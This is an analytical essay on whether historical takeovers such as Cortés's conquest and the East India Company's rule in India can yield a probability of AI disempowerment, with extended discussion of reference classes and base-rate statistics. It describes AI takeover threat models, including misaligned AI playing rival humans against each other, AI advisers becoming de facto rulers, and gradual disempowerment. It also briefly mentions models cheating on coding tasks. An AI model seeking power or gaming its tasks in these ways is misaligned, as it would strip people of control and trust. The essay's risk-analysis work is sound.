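# Estimating the probability of AI disempowerment from a few historical takeovers

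## What historical takeovers are used to show about AI

Several times in the past six centuries, a small group of outsiders has gained lasting control over a much larger society. The best-known cases are the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru in the 1500s and the rise of the East India Company, an English trading firm that came to govern much of India. Some writers on AI risk cite these takeovers as precedents. They reason that if a few hundred soldiers could conquer an empire, AI systems might one day do something similar to humanity. Whether a few conquests can be used to estimate a probability, and whether that estimate would be useful, is a separate and more technical question.

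Disempowerment, the outcome these writers fear, is a lasting loss of humans' ability to decide what happens to them and their societies. Extinction is one form of it, and *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* gives it as its example of permanent disempowerment. But people can also lose control and survive, as they did in India under the East India Company, where an enormous population had very little say over its taxes, courts or wars. The probability that AI disempowers humanity is therefore at least as high as the probability that AI wipes humanity out, and it could be much higher.

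AI takeover scenarios usually involve a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI might be misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. The paper separately lists the risk of a takeover by the people who control the AI. The distinction matters because some of the historical comparisons concern the second risk.

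Disempowerment could come abruptly, in something like a coup, or so gradually that it has no clear date. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researcher Ege Erdil described how a gradual shift might begin, with AI systems growing from a small part of the workforce until they do the vast majority of the work. His fellow guest Tamay Besiroglu thought a peaceful shift of this kind much less worrying than a war, and possibly good for humans, who would have access to a far larger economy. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, was not reassured, because people who see that they are outmatched may settle for meagre concessions without a fight, which he also considers a takeover.

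### The Company and the conquistadors

The East India Company started with a narrow permit. On December 31, 1600, Queen Elizabeth I granted it the exclusive right to trade in the Indian Ocean region, along with permission to set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its business, as The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* recounts. The World's *The company and the state* (2022) describes it as both an extension of the Crown's power, able to call on the Royal Navy, and an agent free to act on its own. For a century and a half it traded, often violently, and gained more powers, including the right to mint money for the Crown in 1677. It then won decisive battles at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764; Talking Points Memo stresses that a private company fought them, not Britain. By 1765 it controlled tax collection in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, with its own army to enforce payment. By 1788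 it was Britain's largest employer, and it had conquered what DT Next's *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled* calls the richest country on earth. Its rule ended after the Indian Rebellion of 1857. Indians did not regain power, because the Company's Indian possessions passed to the British Crown the following year, as Common Dreams reports from the historian William Dalrymple.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three takeovers by small European forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and made his way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, an island city of more than 200,000 people. He took the emperor hostage, left to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had been sent to arrest him, returned to a rebellion, and fought his way out of the city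 with heavy losses. He then raised an uprising among peoples who resented Aztec rule, while smallpox killed many on every side, and took the capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He ambushed the emperor, ruled through him, murdered him and then ruled through puppets, though the Spanish did not complete their hold on the region until 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king draw up a plan in 1506 to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing strategic ports around it. By 1513 he had largely carried it out, usually with a thousand or so European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did, and he had no help from plague or civil war.

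### Who cites these cases, and for what

Kokotajlo wrote his comparison for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and his claim is narrower than its reputation. He concludes that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly. It can do so with a minuscule share of the world's resources, with technology and cunning that are better but not hugely better, with little knowledge of the place, and while its members fight among themselves. From this he infers that a takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people sometimes think. He says outright that he is no historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, even if they are suggestive. (He also defends himself against the charge of picking only the winners, and he has changed his mind twice about how much disease explains.)

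Kokotajlo's argument depends more on why the conquests worked than on the troop numbers. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubts it, so he looks for an explanation besides weapons. His guess, which he labels as non-expert, is that the Spanish and Portuguese had more strategic and diplomatic skill because, unlike their victims, they had done this sort of thing before.

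Cortés's force was small only if one excludes his native allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlán, so the Spanish made up roughly one percent of the winning army. Kokotajlo accepts this, and it leads him to picture an AI takeover less as robots against humans than as a war between two human factions, one of which has AI advisers who end up as the real rulers. A reader may still conclude that Mexico fell to a civil uprising with a Spanish core, which is a rather different precedent from 500 men beating an empire.

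Part of the podcast episode *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy* (Torenberg, Smith and Patel, 2025) is about how AI could reshape global power. In the transcript given by CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*, Patel worries most that AIs will play humans off against each other, much as the East India Company did with Indian provinces until it controlled India. He also cites the conquistadors, saying that a couple of hundred people showed up at the border and took over an empire of ten million, and that this happened "two to three times".

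Erdil disputed this kind of comparison in his own conversation with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that a huge imbalance of power isn't enough to predict what will happen. The United States could easily invade Guatemala but doesn't, because it would gain little. AIs that already earned almost all the income in an economy would likewise gain little by robbing humans, and would harm themselves by wrecking the rules that let everyone cooperate. Patel answered that the East India Company could have gone on trading with the Mughals, the dynasty that ruled much of India, but took over anyway. He added that quarrels among the AIs wouldn't necessarily save humans, since Cortés had to fight other Spaniards and the Aztecs still lost. Erdil granted that a takeover was possible, but called this a "weaker claim". He doubted that it would happen mainly because he saw no sign of such ambitions in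 the behaviour of present AI systems. Patel did see some signs, and pointed to models that cheat on coding tasks.

Longer lists of precedents also include the Normans in England, the Manchus in Ming China (whom a Chinese general let through the Great Wall to help put down rebels, and who stayed to rule), the Bolsheviks in Petrograd in 1917, and even rabbits in Australia. These lists are meant to show that worries about AI follow patterns people have already seen in many fields, and they can do that well. But their compilers choose each case because something went wrong in it, so the length of a list doesn't show how often things go wrong.

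One prominent comparison with the Company is about the power of technology firms more than AI systems seizing power. The political scientist Allison Stanger compared the Company's gradual colonisation of India with the spread of technology firms into public life and with the rapid entry of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, into American government. A summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes Stanger's warning of "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns", meaning companies and the people who run them. Stanger's follow-up in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), also describes private firms taking on public functions, as the Company did when it taxed and judged millions. In the terms of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, this is closer to human takeover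 than to AI takeover, so Stanger's comparison does not present the Company as a forerunner of misaligned AI.

### Four uses of a precedent

People who cite these conquests are doing at least four different things with them, sometimes within a single conversation.

The most modest is to prove that something is possible. If someone insists that a small and badly informed group could never take control of a large society, Cortés refutes them, and one genuine case is enough. A hundred failed expeditions would not weaken the refutation at all. This is what Kokotajlo is doing, and what Erdil conceded. (It is a proof about humans, of course. Carrying it over to AI takes a further argument.)

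A precedent can also illustrate a mechanism, as in Patel's point about the Indian provinces. Neighbouring rulers fear one another more than they fear the newcomer, so each gains by bargaining for the newcomer's help. Every bargain leaves the newcomer a little stronger, and by the time the rulers notice the pattern, none of them can resist alone. To apply this to AI, one has to argue that rival governments or companies will fear each other more than they fear the AI systems they rely on, and that the systems can turn each bargain to their own advantage. The argument depends on whether these conditions are present, and hardly at all on how often the mechanism has operated in the past.

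A different use of historical takeovers is to estimate a base rate, the share of comparable cases in which a takeover happened. For this purpose, the hundred failed expeditions matter as much as the successes. Patel leaned toward this use when he told Erdil that the Company and the conquistadors were "the reference class", meaning the set of past cases to compare the new one with.

Finally, a precedent can supply a starting estimate that the forecaster expects to revise. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) collects reference classes for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that surpasses people across the board). He notes that some consider these classes the best place to start a forecast, even though they often feel unintuitive. He also says that superhuman AGI is in a real sense unprecedented. These two statements are consistent if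 the forecaster starts with the historical figure and then adjusts it up or down using evidence about AI itself.

It is a mistake to treat proof that takeovers are possible as proof that they are common. If we accept the three conquests as takeovers, the rate depends on the number of trials, meaning occasions on which a takeover could have happened, whether or not it did. Using invented totals, the rate would be 100 percent with 3 trials, 10 percent with 30, and 1 percent with 300. Takeovers would be "occasionally possible" in all three cases. Patel's "two to three times" also gives the number of takeovers without the number of trials.

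A little probability theory makes the point sharper. Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of ending in a takeover, and the trials do not affect one another. The chance of seeing at least one takeover in *n* trials is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 300 trials and a *p* of 1 percent, the chance of at least one takeover is about 95 percent. With a *p* of 50 percent, a takeover is almost certain. Knowing only that a takeover happened at some point in those 300 trials is therefore almost no evidence about whether the rate is 1 percent or 50. With only 10 trials, the chance would be about 10 percent at the low rate and 99.9 percent at the high one, so a takeover would be strong evidence for the high rate. But using that evidence requires knowing that there were only 10 trials, and nobody can learn that from accounts of successful takeovers. Kokotajlo does say that the conquistadors did not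 have many failures to set against their successes. That is a claim about the total number of attempts, and checking it requires a list of them.

### From precedent to forecast

Suppose an editor wants to know whether a first-time author will deliver a book on time. Of the last 50 first-time authors her firm signed, 15 did. Those 50 authors are what forecasters call her reference class, and the share who delivered on time, 30 percent, is the base rate. If she forecasts from how similar cases turned out and leaves aside the details of this one, she is taking the outside view. But this author is also a journalist used to deadlines and has a new baby, and each of those facts suggests a different reference class.

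A model-based forecast splits the route to an outcome into steps and gives each step a probability. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* has four such steps: AI capable of disempowering humanity is practically possible by 2100; if it is possible, somebody will build it; some of what they build will be misaligned; and disempowering humanity would be useful to AI with a wide range of misaligned goals. A forecaster who gave each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would arrive at a total of 41 percent, or about 6 percent if each step had a 50 percent chance.

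Kokotajlo bases his own estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe on how AI development might go, not on a count of past conquests. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 he put it at around 70 percent, partly because so many things have to go right to avoid it. The leading developers must slow down enough to make their systems safe, without slowing so much that a rival overtakes them, and the powerful people involved must agree to share power. The writer Scott Alexander, who worked with him on the same scenario of the coming years, also reasoned about how AI development might go, but said about 20 percent.

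A probability estimated from history would at least have a different source from the model-based forecasts. The forecaster first has to define the event, which is already difficult with the three conquerors because Albuquerque took ports but left the empires behind them standing. The next step is to choose which cases to compare with AI. Estimates based on colonial companies and conquistadors will differ from those based on powerful states that leave weak neighbours alone, as in Erdil's example of the United States and Guatemala. The cases should come from a list compiled without regard to outcome, so that it includes the expeditions that sank, starved or went home. The forecaster can then calculate a probability, usually from very few cases, so the formula needs some care. If several comparisons look reasonable, the forecaster has to combine their results, and then decide how much to discount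 them because AI systems differ from human conquerors. Finally, the forecaster compares the result with the model-based forecasts and judges which to trust more when they disagree.

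## Deciding what counts as a takeover and what counts as a trial

The base rate of takeovers is the number of takeovers divided by the number of trials. Car insurers can calculate a base rate for crashes because they know how many drivers they covered and how many of them crashed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts them with people forecasting an AI catastrophe, who have no comparable record of past cases. A history of the East India Company describes two and a half centuries of forts, treaties, sieges and bribes, and the forecaster has to decide which of these were takeovers and which were chances at one before counting either.

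The choice of what counts as a takeover and what counts as a trial can change the estimate a lot. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2 percent a year. With a threshold of 10 percent of the population, the same history gives a rate of 0.2 percent a year.

### Control of what?

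A takeover requires lasting control, and "control" could mean at least four things in the cases described so far.

Holding a port is probably too loose a test for a takeover, because it would count ports that the Company was invited to fortify or merely rented. Cortés, Pizarro, Albuquerque and the Company would all pass it. Nick Robins's *The Corporation That Changed the World* (2012) dates the Company's fort at Madras to 1639. But a weak local rajah had invited the Company to build that fort, and its directors in London were angry that their men had accepted, according to the historian Bruce Lenman's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company* in History Today. In 1668 Charles II, who had received Bombay in a dowry and thought it an expensive nuisance, rented it to the Company for £10 a year.

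Control of revenue is a stricter test. Albuquerque fails it because he held only ports. The Company qualifies in 1765, when it began taxing 10 million Bengalis, twice the population of England, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022). Cortés and Pizarro also qualify, because they took over whole states.

If a takeover means gaining control of government, the same three cases count, but their dates are less clear. After Plassey in 1757, the Company put a puppet on the throne of Bengal. Robert Clive, who had won the battle, told the directors that this ruler would be a front, so that the Company could take all the revenue with less offence to rival Europeans. Clive didn't tell Parliament outright that the Company was sovereign there until 1769. In Peru, forty years passed between Pizarro's ambush and full Spanish control. The forecaster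 therefore has to say whether ruling through a puppet counts. It probably should, because a test based on formal office would miss the AI advisers in Kokotajlo's scenario.

Finally, the test could be control of a whole subcontinent. Only the Company passes, and not until 1819, when it had defeated the last of the big Indian powers in its way. A stricter reading would put the date at 1849, when it conquered the Punjab. The same facts therefore give four, three or one takeovers, depending on the test.

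Forecasts about AI usually concern a permanent loss of power by all of humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), writes about humanity as a whole losing power permanently and against its will. No historical case meets that standard. In 1819 most of the world was outside the Company's control, and Indians regained power when British rule ended in 1947. Anyone who uses Bengal to estimate the risk to humanity assumes that the chance of taking over one country for a long time is similar to the chance of taking over every country permanently. That assumption may be reasonable, but the count of historical takeovers provides no evidence for it.

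### One company or 165 years

Suppose the forecaster settles on control of revenue, so that the Company's takeover happened in 1765. The denominator is still open.

If each company is a trial, the record is one takeover in one trial, or 100 percent, which is correct but useless until other chartered companies are added. Kokotajlo defends his own examples by counting prizes instead. He points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that there was only one Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to conquer. By that count, Europeans won nearly every big prize they tried for. If each expedition is a trial, the result also depends on all the lesser conquerors, and he mentions dozens who did well without matching his three.

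If each year is a trial, counting from the charter at the end of 1600 to 1765 gives one takeover in about 165 years, or 0.6 percent a year. Starting in 1608, when a Company ship first called at an Indian port, Surat, changes this only slightly, to one in 157 years. The estimate depends much more on which event counts as the takeover. Counting the gain of a port in 1639 gives one in 39 years, or 2.6 percent a year, while counting supremacy in India in 1819 gives one in 219 years, or just under 0.5 percent a year.

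A yearly rate also gives every year the same chance of a takeover, when the chances actually varied widely. By 1655 the garrison at Madras was down to 25 men, so the Company was in no position to conquer anyone that year. Three decades later it went to war with the Mughal Empire, and that war suggests a third way of counting.

### Child's War, and counting by conflict

In the 1680s Sir Josiah Child, a London financier who led the Company, set out to win by force fortified ports in India under the Company's own authority and trade free of customs duties. King James II backed the plan. Ten ships left England with six companies of infantry, but three of the ships never arrived. No officer on board ranked above lieutenant, so the merchants in Bengal took command. Their chief, Job Charnock, surprised the Mughal forces at the river port of Hugli in October 1686 and drove them out.

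Charnock then stopped to negotiate, although his orders were to seize and fortify another port, Chittagong. The Mughal viceroy's cavalry pushed the English out of Hugli and down the river to an unhealthy island, where fever killed most of the remaining men. Even so, an English naval blockade was costing the viceroy customs revenue, and the two sides were close to a compromise. Then Captain Heath arrived with reinforcements, bombarded the town of Balasore and evacuated everybody to Madras. On the west coast, the Company's commander at Bombay had angered the emperor Aurangzeb by interfering with pilgrims on their way to Mecca. A Mughal admiral landed at Bombay with 20,000 men and besieged the castle until the Company gave in. In February 1690 Aurangzeb let it trade again, in return for an admission of guilt and a fine of 150,000 rupees, then about £15,000. In Lenman's view, the Company was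 still insignificant compared with the emperor.

Child's War counts as a trial that the Company lost, rather than just a trade dispute, if the test is whether victory could have led to control. That test makes more sense than intent to rule, which might force a forecaster to leave out Plassey. Lenman grants that Child probably never aimed to rule Bengal directly, but adds that Clive didn't either in 1757. He sees no reason to think that an English victory in the 1680s would have ended differently from Clive's, which led to direct rule. The directors' letters do suggest some ambition. In 1689, with the war going badly, they told their men in Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India".

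The table lists the Company's main wars with rulers in the subcontinent up to 1819. The results of the Mysore wars come from Mark Cartwright's *Anglo-Mysore Wars* (2022), and the results of the Maratha and Nepal wars come from the companion article, *Anglo-Maratha Wars* (2022).

| Conflict | Opponent | Result for the Company | Who ruled the opponent's land afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's War, 1686–90 | Mughal Empire | Lost | The Mughals, as before |
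| Plassey campaign, 1756–57 | Bengal | Won | A puppet of the Company |
| Buxar campaign, 1763–65 | Bengal, Awadh and the Mughal emperor | Won | The Company took the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa |
| First Mysore War, 1767–69 | Mysore | Stalemate | Its own ruler |
| First Maratha War, 1775–82 | Maratha Confederacy | Stalemate | Its own rulers |
| Second Mysore War, 1780–84 | Mysore | Won, or drawn | Its own ruler, within the old borders |
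| Third Mysore War, 1790–92 | Mysore | Won | Its own ruler, with much less land |
| Fourth Mysore War, 1799 | Mysore | Won | A puppet of the Company |
| Second Maratha War, 1803–05 | Two Maratha rulers | Won | Their own rulers, under Company supervision |
| Nepal War, 1814–16 | Nepal | Won | Its own ruler |
| Third Maratha War, 1817–19 | Maratha Confederacy | Won | The Company, with princes left in charge of minor matters |

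That makes eight wins, two stalemates and one defeat, a success rate of 73 percent. Scoring the wars involves judgement, though. Cartwright counts the Second Mysore War as a win for the Company because the ruler of Mysore had to ask for peace. But the treaty restored the previous borders, and the Company had suffered a crushing defeat at Pollilur. Counting the war as a draw lowers the rate to 64 percent.

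The Company could win a war without taking over its opponent's society. Only four of the eleven wars, or 36 percent, ended with the Company in control of its opponent's land (Plassey, Buxar, the Fourth Mysore War and the Third Maratha War). Plassey and Buxar were arguably two stages of one takeover, and counting them that way gives three takeovers in eleven wars, or 27 percent. The list of wars could also be longer, since the Company fought the Rohillas of northern India twice in this period and the French several times.

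Another reason to distrust these percentages is that the Company was no longer a small firm starting from scratch in the later wars. Bengal's revenue helped pay for them, and by 1817 the Company had the largest army in Asia and was recruiting its enemies' soldiers with better and more regular wages. The question that matters for AI is how a small outsider gets its first big foothold. Only the first three wars help answer it, and only one of them ended in a takeover.

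### The count that stops at success

A subtler flaw in the yearly count is that it ends in 1765 because the takeover happened then. A forecaster doing the same calculation in 1750 would have counted no takeovers in 150 years and estimated a rate of zero, compared with 0.6 percent in 1765. Lenman remarks that if Europeans had been expelled from Asia as late as 1750, they would have left very little trace outside the Philippines.

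Statisticians call this kind of counting inverse binomial sampling. Researchers continue until they have seen a set number of successes, whereas in the ordinary kind they fix the number of trials in advance (*Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods*, 2025). J. B. S. Haldane first discussed the method in 1945, according to *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008).

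Coins show what goes wrong. Ask a large crowd to toss coins, each person stopping at the first head and reporting one divided by the number of tosses. Half the crowd get a head immediately and report 100 percent. A quarter need two tosses and report 50 percent, and so on. The average report is 69 percent, although every coin is fair. In general, if the true chance per trial is *p*, the average report is

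−*p* ln(*p*) / (1 − *p*).

If the true rate is one in 165, or about 0.61 percent, this comes to about 3.1 percent, which is five times too high. Most of the excess comes from a few companies that succeed early by luck. But the typical report is also too high, because half of all such companies would succeed within 115 years and report at least 0.87 percent.

When counting stops at the *r*-th success, on trial *N*, the standard correction is to use the unbiased estimate (*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1) instead of *r*/*N*, provided *r* is at least 2, as *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) sets out. Intuitively, the stopping rule guarantees that the last trial will be a success, so that trial should come off both the top and the bottom of the fraction. If the Company's *second* takeover had come in year 165, the correction would lower the estimate from 2/165 to 1/164, roughly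 half. With just one takeover, the same subtraction gives 0/164, which must be wrong because a takeover has happened. A single success that also determines when counting stops gives very little information about the rate.

Forecasters who start from a prior (the probabilities they held before looking at the cases) and update it by Bayes' rule don't need the correction. The chance of 164 years without a takeover followed by a year with one is *p*(1 − *p*)^164, and the update is the same whether they planned to watch for 165 years or until a takeover happened. They still have to account for why they chose to watch this company.

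Extending the count to the end of Company rule in 1858 would not help, because a company cannot take over a province it already holds. A better method is to pick a closing date, say 1800, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and count each company's years until it takes over, gives up or reaches that date. This method works well when there are many companies, but it hardly works with only one.

### What would a trial be for AI?

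To apply a historical takeover rate to AI, the forecaster has to choose a unit that can be counted in both cases. There are four obvious candidates.

The first is the developer, which is the natural reading of Allison Stanger's comparison of technology firms with the Company, as the Berkman Klein Center summarises it. This reading fits if the fear is that the people running a firm will take over. If the fear is misaligned AI, the developer looks more like the rajah who invited the traders to build a fort.

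Alternatively, each AI system could count as a trial, as each expedition did for the conquistadors. Including every chatbot and spam filter would bring the rate close to zero, but most of those systems could not have taken over, just as 25 men in Madras could not have conquered India. The count should include only systems that could have taken over, and people disagree about how capable a system must be to do that.

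Treating each year as a trial assumes that the chance of a takeover stays roughly constant. The Company's chance changed over time. According to Lenman, Clive succeeded where Child had failed because English military capacity had grown and the Mughal Empire had lost its cohesion. AI capabilities are changing much faster than musket technology did, so the assumption probably fits AI even less well.

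The last candidate counts the whole arrival of AI more capable than humans as a single trial. This is close to what forecasters mean when they give one overall number. The survey's questions about "future AI advances" produced median answers of 5 or 10 percent, and one version set a limit of 100 years. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5 percent covers the period to 2070, and he notes that it would be higher if he chose a later date or assumed that sufficiently advanced AI gets built. The nearest historical match, the entire arrival of European sea power in the Indian Ocean from Vasco da Gama's landing in 1498 onward, happened once.

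Converting a rate from one of these units to another requires an assumption that the historical record doesn't supply. Suppose a good list of companies gave a rate of 10 percent per company (an invented figure). If the arrival of advanced AI counts as one company, the risk is 10 percent. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance, the risk of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. If a thousand deployed systems each have that chance, takeover is practically certain. If instead the total risk is 10 percent, spread evenly over a thousand independent systems, each system has about one chance in 9,500 of taking over.

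The calculations for five developers and a thousand systems both assume that the trials are independent, which is doubtful for AI. A thousand copies of one model have had the same training, so if one would seize power given the chance, the others probably would too, and together they may count as little more than one trial. Systems from rival developers are less alike, and some might help to stop the others, but developers copy one another's methods and could make the same mistakes. Counting the whole transition as one company also assumes that a world with many developers offers no more openings for a takeover than a single trading firm did.

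### Definitions to write down first

An estimator who sees the totals before choosing the definitions can get almost any answer, so the definitions should be on paper before the counting starts. Other choices would be defensible, but a usable set might read:

1. A host society is a territory whose ruler collects its taxes. Bengal counts as one, even while it nominally belonged to the Mughal Empire.
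2. A takeover has happened when an outside party, which began with less than a tenth of the host society's armed men, controls its taxes and its senior appointments for at least 20 years. Control through a puppet counts. The takeover dates from the first of those years.
3. A trial is one outside organisation that keeps armed men in one host society, whatever it intends to do with them. Separate wars by the same organisation against the same society belong to the same trial.
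4. Each trial runs from the arrival of the armed men until takeover, departure or 1800, whichever comes first.
5. If a case is doubtful, the estimator scores it both ways and publishes both rates.
6. One organisation in the past corresponds to one AI developer whose systems are capable enough to take over. The estimator states how many such developers to expect, and how likely they are to fail together.

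Under these rules, Albuquerque's ports do not count as a takeover, and Child's War counts as an early part of the Company's single trial in Bengal, which the Company eventually won. The sixth rule is the hardest to settle through historical research. At a rate of 10 percent per organisation, it determines whether the estimate is 10 percent or 41 percent.

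## Choosing between colonial and other precedents

Anyone who defines a takeover as armed outsiders gaining control of a society's taxes is already comparing AI with armed outsiders. Other people compare it with a newly evolved species, nuclear power or a trading partner, and each comparison has a different historical record and gives a different rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. It is much older than AI, and they have not agreed on a solution.

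### One event, many classes

*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by an experienced forecaster, uses the lifespan of Kim Jong Un, the ruler of North Korea, to illustrate the problem of choosing a reference class. Kim was then about 37, and male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. But his father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82, while his brother died at 46. Perhaps dictators are a better class, or dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and was later killed, though Kim is the only member of that last class.

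In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known rule for choosing a reference class, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A broad class ignores things we know about the case, while a very narrow one has too few members to give a stable rate. The rule works when the candidate classes fit inside one another, but often they only overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 past ventures had strong local allies and 12 of them (30 percent) ended in a takeover. Suppose also that trading firms ran 50 ventures and 2 of those (4 percent) ended in one. Only three ventures belong to both groups, which is too few to use. The estimate for a new venture by a trading firm with strong local allies could then be 30 percent or 4 percent. Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which to use, because neither class falls within the other.

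The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem arises however probability is defined, not only when it is defined as a frequency. If probability is a physical tendency, one has to say whether the tendency belongs to a particular AI developer, developers in general, or the whole world economy. If it measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, one has to say which evidence. People who treat probability as personal belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then they have no advice for someone who wants to know what to believe about AI. If they require beliefs to follow known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

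Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, uses physics to defend frequentism. Roughly, he derives probabilities from the frequencies that almost all possible starting states of a physical system would produce. He accepts that some everyday uses of probability don't fit this account and need another. The chance of an AI takeover is surely one of these, since we can't realistically derive it from the positions and momenta of particles.

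A more recent reply gives up the search for a uniquely correct class. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which keeps some features of a situation, ignores the rest and turns what it kept into a number. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, they presumably looked up women with the same genetic mutation. Other doctors might have sorted their patients differently. For Höltgen, what makes such numbers useful is calibration, meaning that the predictions for a set of events add up to the number of events that happen:

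*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ,

where each *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives 100 events a 60 percent chance each, about 60 of them should happen.

Checking calibration works well in medicine, where there are many patients, but it helps less with AI. Four of the East India Company's eleven wars ended with the Company in control of its opponent's land. A forecaster who gave every war a 4 in 11 chance of ending this way would be calibrated over the eleven wars, because the predictions add up to four. So would a forecaster who gave those four wars 100 percent and the others zero, yet their forecasts differ for every war. The arrival of AI more capable than humans is a single event, so there is no total to check. Calibration can show whether a method would have worked on past newcomers, but not whether AI belongs among them.

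*AI as Normal Technology* concludes that existential risk from AI has no reference class. Most people who want a probability based on history settle for the closest classes they can find.

### Companies, conquistadors and the colonised

Chartered companies resemble AI systems mainly in how they gained their power. A government created them for a limited purpose, found them useful and let them do more. The people nominally in charge then struggled to control agents they could not watch, which looks a lot like the worry about misaligned AI. The East India Company's London directors had this problem when their men accepted the fort at Madras, and again when Job Charnock disregarded his orders in Bengal.

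The East India Company took control of Bengal, but never of Britain, the society that created it. Parliament gradually increased its control over the Company, and the Crown eventually took over its possessions. With AI, the society that builds the systems is also the one that might lose control to them, so the Company's record in Britain may be as relevant as its record in India, and it is far more comforting. The reference class also gives a lower takeover rate once it includes companies that only traded. The Muscovy and Levant Companies did business for generations without coming to rule Russia or the Ottoman Empire.

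The conquistadors appeal to people who expect a takeover to be fast, because a small group with better strategy beat a large society that did not understand what it was dealing with. Among the classes of human newcomers, conquistadors probably have the highest rate of takeover, partly because of how the class is named. "Conquistador" means conqueror, and historians don't usually use the word for men whose expeditions failed, so the class contains mostly successes. "Armed Spanish expeditions to the American mainland before 1600" would be a fairer class, and its rate would be lower.

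Jean-Paul Carvalho, an Oxford economist, also looks to colonialism, but for a different reason. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he calls the devastation of indigenous societies the "closest precedent" for what AI might do to humans. His essay describes an extreme possibility, not a forecast, and deliberately leaves aside the danger of losing control of AI. The threat he describes comes from the people who own AI. As AI replaces workers, these owners no longer need an educated, healthy population, and they have less reason to pay for one or to share power with it.

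The colonial comparison supports one part of this story, a collapse in people's abilities. Colonial governments confiscated land and children and attacked rituals, hunting, fishing and political institutions. Many communities lost skills they had practised for thousands of years, along with the adults who would have taught them. Carvalho thinks AI could start a similar spiral. Suppose a program improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85 percent of them. A student who sees this may decide not to learn to code. Because fewer students learn, the same program might beat 95 percent of the next generation without improving, so employers use it more and even fewer students learn to code. Unemployment would make this worse by leaving neighbourhoods with fewer working adults for children to imitate.

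The comparison has an obvious weakness, since colonial governments broke these societies by force, while people would mostly adopt AI because it was useful to them. Carvalho could answer that the spiral requires only a series of individually sensible decisions, but then colonialism is a precedent for the damage and not for its cause. More importantly for forecasting, his cases begin after the colonisers have taken control. They are evidence about how badly a society fares once it has lost power, not about how often a small outsider gains it. They should therefore raise estimates of how severe disempowerment would be, but not change the estimated takeover rate.

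### Species, inventions and states

People arguing about superhuman AI often compare its arrival to the arrival of humans among other animals. Freitas-Groff gives the main reason to take this comparison seriously. Most arguments for the danger are about intelligence or a sudden jump in capability, and if those arguments are right, they should also hold for intelligent species. The human case fits them fairly well, since many large animals died out soon after humans reached their part of the world, and humans now use much of the earth's land.

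The class of newly dominant species gives the most alarming results. Freitas-Groff finds that these species wiped out between 0 and 67 percent of the others, depending on which animals are counted. *Homo sapiens* may have helped to wipe out the Neanderthals, but climate change is a serious alternative explanation for most of the other extinctions of human species. The best reason to doubt the comparison with AI is that mammoths, unlike AI developers, did not design the species that threatened them, and had no chance to test early versions of it, keep the gentler ones or negotiate.

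An engineer might find it more natural to count AI among inventions that people feared. Freitas-Groff thinks AI perhaps belongs most obviously there. Using this class lowers the estimate sharply, because no invention has yet wiped out humanity or taken control of it. But the result depends on which inventions someone decides seemed threatening enough to include, and a longer list makes AI look safer. The record is also biased, because nobody would be around to count an invention that had caused human extinction. This bias is milder for disempowerment, which would leave witnesses. The most serious objection is that earlier inventions had no goals, so a failing nuclear reactor, for example, can't look for a way around the people trying to shut it down.

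The same reference class can also make AI look more important if one asks how often major inventions transformed society, since that rate is well above zero. But an invention can transform society without disempowering people. The printing press, for example, arguably gave ordinary people more say over their lives.

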